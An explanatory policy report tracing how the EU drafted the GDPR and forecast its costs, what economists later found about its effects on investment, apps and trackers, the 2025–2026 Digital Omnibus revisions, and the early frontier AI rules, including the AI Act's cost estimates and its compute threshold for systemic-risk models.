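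On 12 November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the pilot programme. The health department denied this and said the programme was continuing while the FDA considered comments from a public hearing. McGovern notes that the FDA had awarded no vouchers since Makary left, and that career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. That week the Senate health committee scheduled a vote on Trump's nominee for commissioner, according to RAPS's *This Week*.

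## How the European Union wrote the GDPR, 2009 to 2016

The 1995 directive required each member state to write its own data protection law, and by 2009 the European Union had 27 such laws. The Commission opened a public consultation on reform that May. On 25 January 2012 it proposed the GDPR as a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state, so that one text would replace most of the national laws.

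### Twenty-seven laws

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) identified three problems: differing national laws, people's loss of control over their data, and gaps in the rules for police, which a separate directive addressed. Officials had no evidence that any member state had ever blocked personal data from going to another, so the 1995 directive had worked in that respect. Firms still complained about the expense. In the Commission's worked example, a chain with shops in 15 countries has to notify regulators in ten of them about its customer files, which costs €2,475 in fees and €10,000 for local lawyers.

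The differences also affected people's rights. When a company photographed streets across Europe for an online map, one country's regulator negotiated extra safeguards for residents, and the company refused to offer them anywhere else.

The Commission compared three options. The mildest relied on guidance and voluntary codes, and the strictest on very detailed rules and a new EU agency costing €7–15 million a year. The Commission chose the middle option, a stronger law enforced by national regulators, but also adopted the strictest option's proposal to stop making firms notify regulators of routine processing. It rejected making consent the main legal ground for using data, partly because it expected people to give "artificial" consent to everything.

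### How the Commission reached €2.3 billion

The Commission claimed that its proposal would save firms about €2.3 billion a year. To estimate this, it started with the EU's 21 million firms and assumed that 42% of them bore the cost of complying with data protection law. It took that share from a survey of 383 small firms that volunteered to answer. Other surveys suggested that 21% of firms sold to consumers in other EU countries. The Commission assumed that half of these had a branch or agent abroad and so had to obey the local law, which left 926,272 firms.

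Each of them, it assumed, spent €5,000 per extra country every five years: €2,500 on lawyers, €2,000 on translation and €500 on office work. It put 88,217 firms in one extra country, 264,649 in two or three, and 573,407 in four or more. The published total matches the lowest number of countries in each group:

(88,217 × 1 + 264,649 × 2 + 573,407 × 4) × €5,000 ÷ 5 ≈ €2.911 billion a year

Ending routine notifications would save another €130 million. Against this, firms would pay about €176 million a year for clearer privacy notices, €588 million to document their compliance and €20 million to report data breaches. In millions of euros,

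2,911 + 130 − 176 − 588 − 20 = 2,257

The Commission's technical annex puts the net saving at only €1.557 billion, apparently because it counts the whole one-off cost of the new notices in a single year.

Both totals cover only paperwork. They leave out €320 million a year for data protection officers, the staff or consultants who would supervise a firm's compliance. They also leave out data protection impact assessments, in which a firm studies the risks of a project before starting it. The Commission estimated that a small one would cost €14,000 and a large one €149,000.

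If the cost of data protection officers is included, the saving disappears once differing laws cost firms only a third of what the Commission assumed. The saving therefore depends on the Commission's assumption of €5,000 per country, for which the evidence was weak. Of the 383 small firms surveyed, 78 had ever paid for legal advice on data protection, and only 18 had spent more than €700.

The Commission's Impact Assessment Board reviewed a draft in September 2011. The board's *Impact Assessment on Reform of Personal Data Protection in the EU* (2011) asked for more evidence that differing laws were a problem, a "clear and robust" basis for the estimates, and more analysis of small firms and competitiveness. Officials then redid the calculations and added an annex on competitiveness.

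Most of the Commission's discussion of innovation is in that late annex. Fewer than four in ten Europeans trusted shops, phone companies or internet companies with their data. The Commission reasoned that stronger rules would make people more willing to share data and buy online, and that European firms could become leaders in privacy technology. BEUC (2012), which represents consumer organisations, made the same argument about trust. The argument is plausible, but the annex does not estimate the size of the effect, and its summary table lists no harm to innovation. The Commission acknowledged that detailed legislation could slow innovation, but only when discussing the strictest option, which it had rejected.

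### Why other forecasters found a loss

Britain's Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the proposal and got 143 responses. Rights groups mostly welcomed the proposal and businesses worried about the burden, according to the ministry's *Call for Evidence on the European Commission's data protection proposals* (2012). In November 2012 the ministry published its own assessment, which put the net cost to Britain at £100–360 million a year. For 2016–17 the ministry expected benefits of £150 million and costs of £370 million, according to Information Age's *New EU data rules will cost UK £220m a year, says MoJ*. The main cost items below come from *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals*, a summary by the law firm Hunton.

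| Yearly effect | Commission, whole EU | Ministry of Justice, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | €3,041 million | £150 million |
| Data protection officers | €320 million, left out of the total | £160 million |
| Impact assessments | No yearly figure | £80 million |
| Reporting breaches | €20 million | £90 million |
| Documenting compliance | €588 million | £30 million |

The ministry called the €2.3 billion a significant overestimate, but it and the Commission disagreed less about the savings than this suggests. Britain had roughly a twelfth of the EU's firms, so its share of the Commission's gross savings would have been about £200 million. The ministry projected a net cost instead of a net saving mainly because it expected higher costs. The Commission expected only 1,000 extra breach reports a year across the Union, at €20,000 each, for a total of €20 million. The ministry expected breach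 reporting to cost more than five times that in Britain alone.

The Commission and the UK government also read the rule on data protection officers differently. The proposal exempted firms with fewer than 250 employees unless their core activity required "regular and systematic monitoring" of people. The Commission thought this would cover only a few small specialist firms, such as headhunters, which would hire a consultant when they needed one. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Government response to Justice Select Committee's opinion* (2013) estimates that 42,000 small British firms might need an officer, at a total cost of £30–180 million depending on the hours worked. The proposal didn't define the phrase, so nobody could say which reading was right.

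The ministry had a reason to find high costs, because it wanted a looser directive instead of a regulation, but it also left some costs out. The proposal abolished the small fee that firms could charge when people asked to see their data. The ministry expected requests to rise by 25–40% as a result, costing £12–37 million a year, but did not include this in its total. Neither government put a money value on the privacy that people would gain.

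In an independent review commissioned by the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, London Economics (2013) surveyed 506 firms and found that 87% could not estimate what the proposal would cost them. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Report Highlights Uncertainty on Cost of Data Protection Reform*, 82% could not say what they were already spending. This undermines every forecast that relied on asking firms, including the most pessimistic British one, by the Direct Marketing Association. Its survey put the average loss at up to £76,000 per company, including lost sales, as reported in Home of Direct Commerce's *New legislation to overhaul data protection rules across Europe*. TechRadar's *ICO says business not ready for EU data protection reforms* gives the total for British business as £47 billion a year, about 130 times the ministry's highest estimate.

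The largest forecast came from a 2013 study by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, paid for by the US Chamber of Commerce. It warned that the EU's output could fall by 0.8–1.3%, or more than €100 billion a year. The figure assumed a serious disruption of trade in services, in which companies lost the usual legal means of sending personal data out of Europe, such as standard contracts. ECIPE (2014) summarised the proposal as "No transfer of EU citizen data as a starting point". That was also true of the 1995 directive, which banned transfers unless an exception applied. The Commission was proposing to keep the exceptions and make some of them easier to use, so the study mostly estimated the effect of restrictions that nobody had proposed.

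One part of its scenario did come true. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, an agreement under which thousands of American firms received personal data from Europe. But the court ruled under the old directive, and most of the firms could switch to contracts.

### Four thousand amendments

Parliament sent the bill to its civil liberties committee, where Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, was in charge of it. Members proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. *EU Data Protection Reform*, a 2013 forum in an economics journal, describes "frenzied lobbying" by companies, research centres and privacy campaigners from both sides of the Atlantic. In early 2013 a group of journalists and activists launched LobbyPlag, a website that compared amendments with lobbyists' papers. It showed that members had copied passages word for word from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of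 Commerce and others. Privacy groups had also supplied wording.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the NSA. They showed that the agency was obtaining data from Google, Facebook and other American internet companies, several of which had been lobbying to weaken the bill. After that, few members of the European Parliament wanted to be seen helping the companies.

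The disclosures also revived a clause restricting companies from giving Europeans' data to foreign authorities. The clause had appeared in a leaked draft from 2011, but the Commission removed it before publication, after lobbying by American officials. Albrecht's committee restored it in October 2013 and raised the maximum fine from 2% of a company's worldwide turnover to 5%. Parliament approved the text in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. A weaker form of the clause survived in the GDPR, but the regulation did not restrain European governments' own intelligence services, since national security is outside EU law.

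The member governments were slower. By late 2012 they broadly agreed that the law needed reform, according to the Council of the European Union (2012), but they were reviewing the text article by article and did not settle a common position until June 2015. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 15 December 2015.

| | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Council, 2015 | Final law, 2016 |
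|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine for a company | 2% of turnover | 5% of turnover or €100 million | 2% of turnover | 4% of turnover or €20 million |
| Reporting a breach to the regulator | Within 24 hours if feasible | Without undue delay | Within 72 hours if the risk is high | Within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely |
| Firms that need an officer | Those with 250 or more employees, or whose core activity is monitoring people | Mainly those handling data on over 5,000 people a year | Only those that another law names | Those whose core activity is large-scale monitoring or use of sensitive data |
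| Using data for an incompatible new purpose | Allowed on most legal grounds | Not allowed | Allowed on more grounds, including legitimate interests | Only with consent or under a specific law |

*Where a cell gives two limits for a fine, the higher one applies.*

### What the innovation arguments won

**Risk.** Britain argued that the Commission was prescribing "processes" when it should regulate "outcomes", and that it made no sense to require the same paperwork from a small online shop and a multinational. Other governments agreed, and most of the duties in the final law depend on risk. A firm must carry out an impact assessment only if its plans are likely to pose a high risk to people, for example when a hospital puts its patients' records into a new system. It must consult the regulator only if the risk would stay high despite its precautions. The regulator then has eight weeks to give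 advice, or 14 in complex cases. The rule on which firms must appoint a data protection officer also changed, as a British parliamentary committee had recommended. It now depends on the kind of data and what the firm does with it, rather than on the number of employees.

In exchange, firms took on more of the burden of proof. They no longer notify the regulator of routine processing, but they must be able to show at any time that they comply.

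Parliament's 2014 text generally required consent for using health data in research, with a narrow exception for work of high public interest. Medical researchers objected that they often could not trace thousands of former patients, and that those who agreed might differ from those who didn't. The Commission's own assessment supported their objection with evidence that differing consent rules had prevented cancer registries from operating in some countries and caused other registries to collapse.

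The researchers won most of this argument. The final law treats research as compatible with whatever purpose the data was first collected for, and lets researchers keep data for longer. Article 89 requires safeguards in return, such as replacing names with codes where the study allows it. It also lets the EU or a member state limit people's rights to see or correct their data, or to object to its use, if those rights would seriously impair the research. The preamble defines research broadly enough to include privately funded work and "technological development", so companies can use these provisions too.

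**Small firms.** The argument for exempting small firms was that a fixed cost weighs more on a firm with five employees than on one with 5,000. The law excuses organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process personal data, unless the processing is more than occasional, involves sensitive data or is likely to put people's rights at risk. A bakery with four employees runs a payroll every month, which is more than occasional, so it has to keep a record of at least that. Very few firms could escape the duty altogether, so this was the weakest of the concessions, although it looked generous.

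**New uses of old data.** Companies that analyse large datasets argued that they can't know in advance which uses will be valuable. The Council proposed letting a company reuse data even for an incompatible purpose if the company's interests outweighed those of the people concerned. Parliament refused, and the final law instead lists what a company should consider when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. The list includes the link between the two purposes, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. For example, a supermarket that collected purchase records for a loyalty scheme could probably use them to predict demand for bread, but probably could not sell them to a health insurer.

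The British government warned that very high fines would make firms overspend on compliance and discourage start-ups that depend on personal data. Parliament was concerned about companies so large that a fixed fine would not matter to them. The final law set the maximum fine at 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion therefore risks a fine of €2 billion, while a start-up risks up to €20 million, which may be many times its turnover. Opponents failed to get a lower ceiling but won discretion for regulators. The Commission's draft had required fines for listed violations, whereas the final law lets regulators weigh the circumstances and issue a reprimand instead.

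Under the Commission's plan, a company operating across the EU would have dealt only with the regulator in the country of its main establishment. This was meant to make expansion cheaper, especially for young firms. But a student in Vienna with a complaint about Facebook would have depended on the Irish regulator, because Facebook's main EU establishment was in Ireland. In December 2013 the Council's top lawyer warned that this arrangement could deny people an effective remedy. As a compromise, the GDPR keeps a lead regulator as the company's main contact but requires it to share draft decisions with the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, a board of all the national regulators decides by a two-thirds majority.

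The Council and Parliament formally adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave firms until 25 May 2018 to comply. To get agreement, they had let member states set their own rules on dozens of points, including research, employment and the age at which children can consent to online services. The Commission's savings forecast had assumed that the cost of differing national laws would fall to zero, and the Commission was still promising savings of €2.3 billion a year when the negotiators reached their deal in December 2015.

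## What the GDPR did to firms and how it is being revised, 2018 to 2026

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, and within six months economists were publishing estimates of its economic cost. Most of these economists measured the change in an outcome in the European Union after that date and subtracted the change elsewhere over the same period. If European start-ups raise 5% less money and American ones raise 10% more, the estimated effect is minus 15 percentage points. This method assumes that the two places would have followed the same trend without the law. It also needs a comparison group that the law did not affect, which is hard to find because the GDPR covers foreign firms that serve people in the EU.

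### Venture capital

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States. They found 17.6% fewer European deals and 39.6% less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. Together those figures would mean that investment had halved, but the paper also estimated a loss of about 15% ($3.38 million out of an average $23.18 million a week for each state and type of technology). The estimates probably differ because a few very large deals make up much of the total, so the result depends on whether one measures the typical deal or the total invested.

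The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, added a comparison with the rest of the world. It found a much smaller effect after the EU adopted the law in 2016 than after the law began to apply in 2018. Investment fell most for newer firms, firms that work with data and firms that sell to consumers. This pattern is the best evidence that the GDPR was responsible, because a general slump in European investment would also have hit firms that sell to businesses and use little data.

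The method can still exaggerate the loss. Suppose an American fund moves $10 million from a start-up in Berlin to one in Boston. Europe has lost $10 million, but the gap between Europe and America has grown by $20 million. Some investment may have shifted this way. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors led European deals, or financed them alone, less often after the GDPR. The lead investor usually vets the company and organises the other investors, so Europe may have lost expertise as well as money.

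None of this work shows whether the start-ups that went unfunded would have been any good, or how many of them planned to make money from data that people did not want to share.

### A third of the apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million Android apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number on offer rose from 2.1 million to 2.8 million by the end of 2017, then fell by almost a million within a year. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%.

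Most of the apps that left had few users, so their departure probably mattered little. The missing new apps matter more if developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. For example, if 1,000 apps normally appear each month and 100 become popular, halving the number of new apps still leaves about 100 popular ones if developers can predict success, but only about 50 if they can't. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which is close to what would happen if developers couldn't predict success. From this they estimated that consumer surplus from apps would eventually be 32% lower.

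In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), computer scientists Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns said that the study had no control group and probably overestimated the exits. Almost every app in the store could have European users, so there were few unaffected apps to compare. Other things were also changing, such as Google's requirement from August 2018 that new apps be built for a recent version of Android.

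Janßen and colleagues partly answered this by noting that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's rules did not apply. But Apple had been tightening its own rules, and from the start of 2018 it rejected many apps that companies had produced from templates. Apple's figures also cover only new apps, so they don't help explain the exits.

A survey in the same study suggests a smaller effect. Of 650 German app developers questioned in October 2019, one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The true shares were higher, because the survey missed developers who had left the business. Still, removals by one developer in seven, in a country where the law applied in full, are hard to reconcile with the loss of a third of all apps worldwide. The GDPR very likely reduced the number of apps, but probably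 by considerably less than the headline figure.

The 32% estimate is even less certain because it comes from a long-run model that uses the number of ratings an app receives as a proxy for usage. The model also treats the disappearance of a torch app that secretly sells its users' locations as a full loss, because users valued the torch. Apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, though that trend had already begun. Janßen and colleagues acknowledged that their total leaves out any gain in privacy.

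### Trackers

Websites use outside vendors to measure their audience, show advertisements and host videos, and many of these vendors collect data on visitors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the big vendors, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the increase in concentration came from vendors that use personal data, and those owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

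Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the results. Four vendors with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market score

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

If the smallest vendor disappears and the others keep the customers they had, their shares become 44%, 33% and 22%, and the score rises by 19% to about 0.36. So concentration can rise this much without Google gaining any customers. The result still shows that small vendors bore more of the burden, perhaps because website owners who worry about fines prefer suppliers with large legal departments.

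Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. One plausible reason is that websites cut back before the deadline out of caution, then relaxed when few fines followed. A study that stopped in July 2018 would have overstated the law's effect on both privacy and competition.

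### Storing less, and tracking whoever is left

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the American firms. The researchers calculated that firms were behaving as if the law had made data 20% more expensive on average.

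This comparison group is better than most because the researchers could match firms by industry and by how much they used the cloud before the GDPR took effect. The GDPR bars firms from keeping personal data they do not need, so part of the 26% drop is compliance. The records cover how much data a firm stored but not what it was, so they cannot be used to determine how much of the missing data would have led to a better product and how much was old customer files at risk of theft.

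Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied what happens when only some people refuse to be tracked. They compared sites in the EU with sites elsewhere, using data from a company that served online travel agencies. After the GDPR, the company could see 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the rest for longer. Advertisers also valued each remaining consumer more, which made up for part of the loss.

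Their explanation is that many of the people who opted out had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. Someone who deletes cookies after each of five visits looks like five people who each came once and never bought anything. When that person opts out, the five false visitors disappear from the company's records, which become more accurate. Opting out therefore protects that person while making everyone else easier to predict.

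It also complicates studies that rely on tracking data. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver found that page views and sales recorded from European users fell by about 12% across 1,084 online firms. They fell partly because some users bought less, perhaps because firms could not advertise to them as well, and partly because others bought as usual but declined to be recorded.

Several studies found little damage from the GDPR. Ran Zhuo and colleagues compared agreements between internet networks to exchange traffic in Europe and in other rich countries, and found no visible effect. Vincent Lefrere and colleagues compared European and American news and media websites. The European sites used fewer trackers and had slightly fewer page views per visitor by the end of the study period, but they published about as much new material as before. Publishers had most feared a drop in new material, since advertising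 pays for much of what they produce. The GDPR seems to have hurt small firms that depended on personal data much more than the internet as a whole.

### Pricing the privacy

These studies all measure what firms lost. Judging whether the GDPR was worth it also requires valuing what people gained, which hardly anyone has tried to do.

How much people value privacy depends on whether they think they already have it. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers at a mall either a $10 gift card that kept purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to the shopper's name, then let them swap. About half of those given the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those given the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. A cost-benefit analysis of the GDPR has to assume either that people already own their privacy or that they have to buy it, and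 the choice could decide the result.

The harms that the law prevents are easier to value in money. In 2025 the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, estimated that the duty to tell people about data breaches had avoided between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft across the EU since 2018. It took American research that found similar laws had cut identity theft by a few per cent, and applied that finding to European losses. The estimate covers one duty and one crime, so the law's total benefit is probably larger, but the estimate depends on Europeans responding to breach notices as Americans did.

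The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied its proposal to revise the GDPR, cites the CNIL's work and a survey in which 95% of respondents thought customers would not buy from a company that failed to protect their data. This fits the Commission's 2012 argument about trust, but data on what customers actually did would be much better evidence than respondents' predictions.

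### How the 2012 forecasts turned out

The Commission forecast 1,000 extra breach reports a year at €20,000 each, or €20 million in total. This was far too low, and Britain's Ministry of Justice came closer. By 2024 firms were filing an average of 363 reports a day, or about 132,000 a year. At €20,000 each, these would cost €2.65 billion, more than the whole net saving of €2.3 billion. Most reports surely cost far less, since many concern something like a misdirected email, but even at €1,000 each the bill would be about €130 million, more than six times the Commission's forecast.

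The saving was supposed to come from uniform rules, and the breach reports also cast doubt on whether the rules are uniform in practice. From May 2018 to January 2025, organisations in the Netherlands filed 171,140 reports and organisations in Italy filed 11,096, although Italy has more than three times as many people. The Dutch total is about 50 times as high per inhabitant, and the rates of actual breaches presumably do not differ that much. Firms and regulators in the two countries plainly do not apply the same legal text in the same way.

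Nobody has shown that the expected saving occurred. The European Commission conceded in 2025 that it is difficult to separate the GDPR's economic effects from those of changing technology and other laws. Even if the true effects are half the published ones, the studies of start-ups and apps contradict the Commission's 2012 summary, which listed no harm to innovation. None of the later studies supports a loss as large as the one the think tank ECIPE warned of, but none measured national output.

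### Draghi's complaint, and Britain's answer

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness at the Commission's request. He counted about 100 European laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that limits on storing and processing data were expensive and made it hard to assemble the large datasets AI developers need. A year later he said in a speech that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones.

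That is the same figure as Demirer's, and it refers to the cost of data, not a firm's total costs. If data makes up 2% of a company's spending, a 20% rise adds 0.4% to the total. The share is higher for companies that train AI models, which were Draghi's main concern.

Britain, which had kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, was the first to revise it, passing the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. The Act lists "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime or responding to an emergency, for which an organisation can use personal data without weighing its own interest against the person's. It lets computers make more decisions alone, provided that people can contest them and no sensitive data is involved. It confirms that commercial research can count as scientific research. But it also raises the maximum fine for unlawful marketing calls and cookies from £500,000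 to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover.

The government predicted that the Act would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years, but much of that was expected to come from provisions unrelated to relaxing data protection. One provided for a national map of buried pipes and cables, which ministers thought would be worth about £400 million a year, mainly because builders would hit fewer of them.

The changes to data protection were modest, partly because British firms receive data from the EU on the condition that British protection remains adequate. The previous government's bill would have narrowed the definition of personal data, but ministers left that out of the new one. The Act has no special rule on training AI with personal data. The House of Lords delayed the bill for weeks over whether AI developers should have to disclose the copyrighted works they use, and the government got it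 through by promising to report on the subject.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission went further than Britain in the Digital Omnibus, which it proposed on 19 November 2025. A separate bill in the same package changes the AI Act. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the savings from the measures at up to €5 billion by 2029. For the GDPR changes, the staff document states only that an exact figure is impossible to calculate.

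When officials consulted on the subject, businesses wanted specific duties clarified or removed, most member states were cautious about amending the GDPR, and almost nobody wanted to reopen it in general. The proposal includes many small changes of this kind. A plumber or a sports club would not have to send a privacy notice to people who already know why it has their details. Firms would report a data breach to the regulator only if it posed a high risk.

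The first of two larger changes concerns what counts as personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the list that links the two, and sends the coded records to a software company. Under the proposal, the records would remain personal data for the hospital, but not for the company if it had no realistic means of working out who the patients were. In principle, the GDPR would then not apply to the company's use of them. The Commission said it was only following a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. It also wanted the power to set criteria for when coded data stops being personal.

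The second change is about AI. Developers train models on vast amounts of text and images, much of it about people who have never heard of the developers, so asking everyone for consent is impractical. The proposal would state in the GDPR that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest, the flexible legal ground that dates from the 1995 directive. It would also excuse developers whose training data contains some sensitive information, such as health or religion, if they had tried to keep it out and removed what they found.

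The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in February 2026. They regretted that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados (2026). According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they welcomed the change to breach reports and several others, but urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data, which they thought went well beyond the court's ruling. They also thought the AI clause was unnecessary because developers could already rely on legitimate interests in some cases.

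The member governments settled their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data but accepted most of what the Commission wanted on AI.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Data protection authorities, February 2026 | Council, October 2026 |
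|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the holder can identify the person | Keep the old one | Keep the old one, and add rules on coded data |
| Training AI on personal data | Name it in the law as a possible legitimate interest | Already possible, so no new clause needed | Name it in the law, with a reference to the right to object |
| Sensitive data left in training sets | Allow it, with conditions | Allow it, with clearer limits and more safeguards | Allow it, with new safeguards |
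| Cookie choices made once, in the browser | Websites must respect them | In favour | Rejected; more kinds of cookie need no consent |

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the cookie rules beforehand. In April, Euronews (2026) had published the opposite complaint, that the Council was abandoning the Commission's ambition and ignoring European companies.

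### What the AI clause would change

Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose lawsuit brought down the Safe Harbor agreement in 2015, called the Council's text a "digital expropriation". His organisation, noyb, argues in *AI* (2026) that the clause would legalise almost any use of personal data, including decades-old chats and posts, if it happened "in the context of AI".

Whether that is right depends on whether developers must still weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, which the text leaves unclear. If they must, the clause adds little to what they can do today. If courts decide that the clause settles that balance in the developers' favour, as noyb expects, it removes the main protection and leaves people with a right to object. That right is less useful here than it was against direct marketing, because people who receive junk mail know who sent it, but most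 people do not know which developers hold their old posts. It is also very hard to remove someone's data from a model after training.

It is also unclear whether European firms would benefit most. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the Commission's savings estimates one-sided and warned that looser rules could entrench foreign technology companies, which already hold most of the data. The same companies gained market share when the rules became stricter in 2018. Large firms seem to have an advantage in both cases, because they can more easily afford to comply with strict rules and have more data to use when the rules are loosened.

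Even one of the smaller changes has attracted opposition. The Commission wants to let firms refuse requests from people who abuse their right to see their data, for example by using that right for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, covered in *Digitaler Omnibus* in November 2026, concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. The data protection authorities also objected to judging a request by its purpose.

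As of December 2026, none of these changes is law. Two committees of the European Parliament share responsibility for the bill, and a draft report from the summer would strengthen privacy protections and undo some of the Commission's relaxations, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the cookie rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), compared with nearly 4,000 for the original GDPR. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating with the Council only after that. Members of Parliament could still request the impact assessment that the Commission skipped.

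## The first frontier AI laws in Europe, California and New York, 2021 to 2026

A companion law to the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment took effect in July 2026, days before the Act's main duties were due to start, and postponed them by more than a year. By then the EU, California and New York had adopted rules for frontier models. None of these rules requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

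### A forecast for ordinary software

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its impact assessment compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. The Commission chose binding requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, and voluntary codes for the rest. Under the proposal, most developers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance before selling them.

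The European Commission estimated the cost for an average system that took €170,000 to develop:

| Requirement | Highest cost per system |
|---|---|
| Checking the data | €2,763 |
| Keeping documentation | €4,390 |
| Informing users | €3,627 |
| Ensuring robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 a year, paid by the user |

It counted only the first three, which came to about €10,000, because a competent developer would test for accuracy anyway and the customer would pay for oversight. It then subtracted a third for work that developers already did, which left €6,000–7,000 per system. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk, so it estimated the total cost for the EU at €100–500 million in 2025.

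ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, estimated the cost at €31 billion over five years. The five rows of the table add up to €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. One forecast in the Commission's assessment put European investment in AI at €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. The think tank's figure is therefore consistent with assuming that every AI system is high-risk and that no developer tests its product unless the law requires it. If 5–15% of systems are high-risk, the same method gives €1.5–4.6 billion.

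The critics were more persuasive about small firms. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing and checking products. The Commission assumed that the firms facing outside inspection already had one. The study behind its estimates estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000–330,000, more than the €170,000 AI system. A medical device maker would already have such procedures, but a start-up selling hiring software might not.

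The Commission expected the rules to discourage some innovation by raising costs and encourage other innovation by increasing trust, but it did not estimate which effect would be larger. It acknowledged that a recruitment program might be profitable only if its maker did not have to stop it from discriminating against women. In that case, the Commission wrote, the right to equal treatment should prevail over the lost business.

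### Rules for models that nobody had costed

None of the options included duties for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions and which other firms build into their own products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add such duties. The average system in the Commission's assessment cost €170,000, while OpenAI's chief executive said training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the old estimates were no guide to the cost of the new duties.

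In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models. They argued that the risk lay in how people used AI, so the law should regulate uses. Under their proposal, developers would publish a description of each model and follow a code of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, both trying to catch up with American rivals.

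Another argument for regulating the models was that it could help innovation. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or repair the model. If the law regulates only the tool, that firm alone must prove that the product complies, though it controls only part of it. Placing duties on a few large developers could make compliance cheaper for thousands of smaller ones.

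The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The compromise included the codes of practice that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but backed them with legal duties and fines.

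A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below the line. With 200 billion parameters it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate smaller models and change the threshold.

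In 2023 very few models exceeded the threshold, so it spared most European developers at first. It is useful because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But the threshold becomes outdated, as the 40-bit limit on exported encryption did. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed it, and better training methods can make a model below it as capable as earlier models above it.

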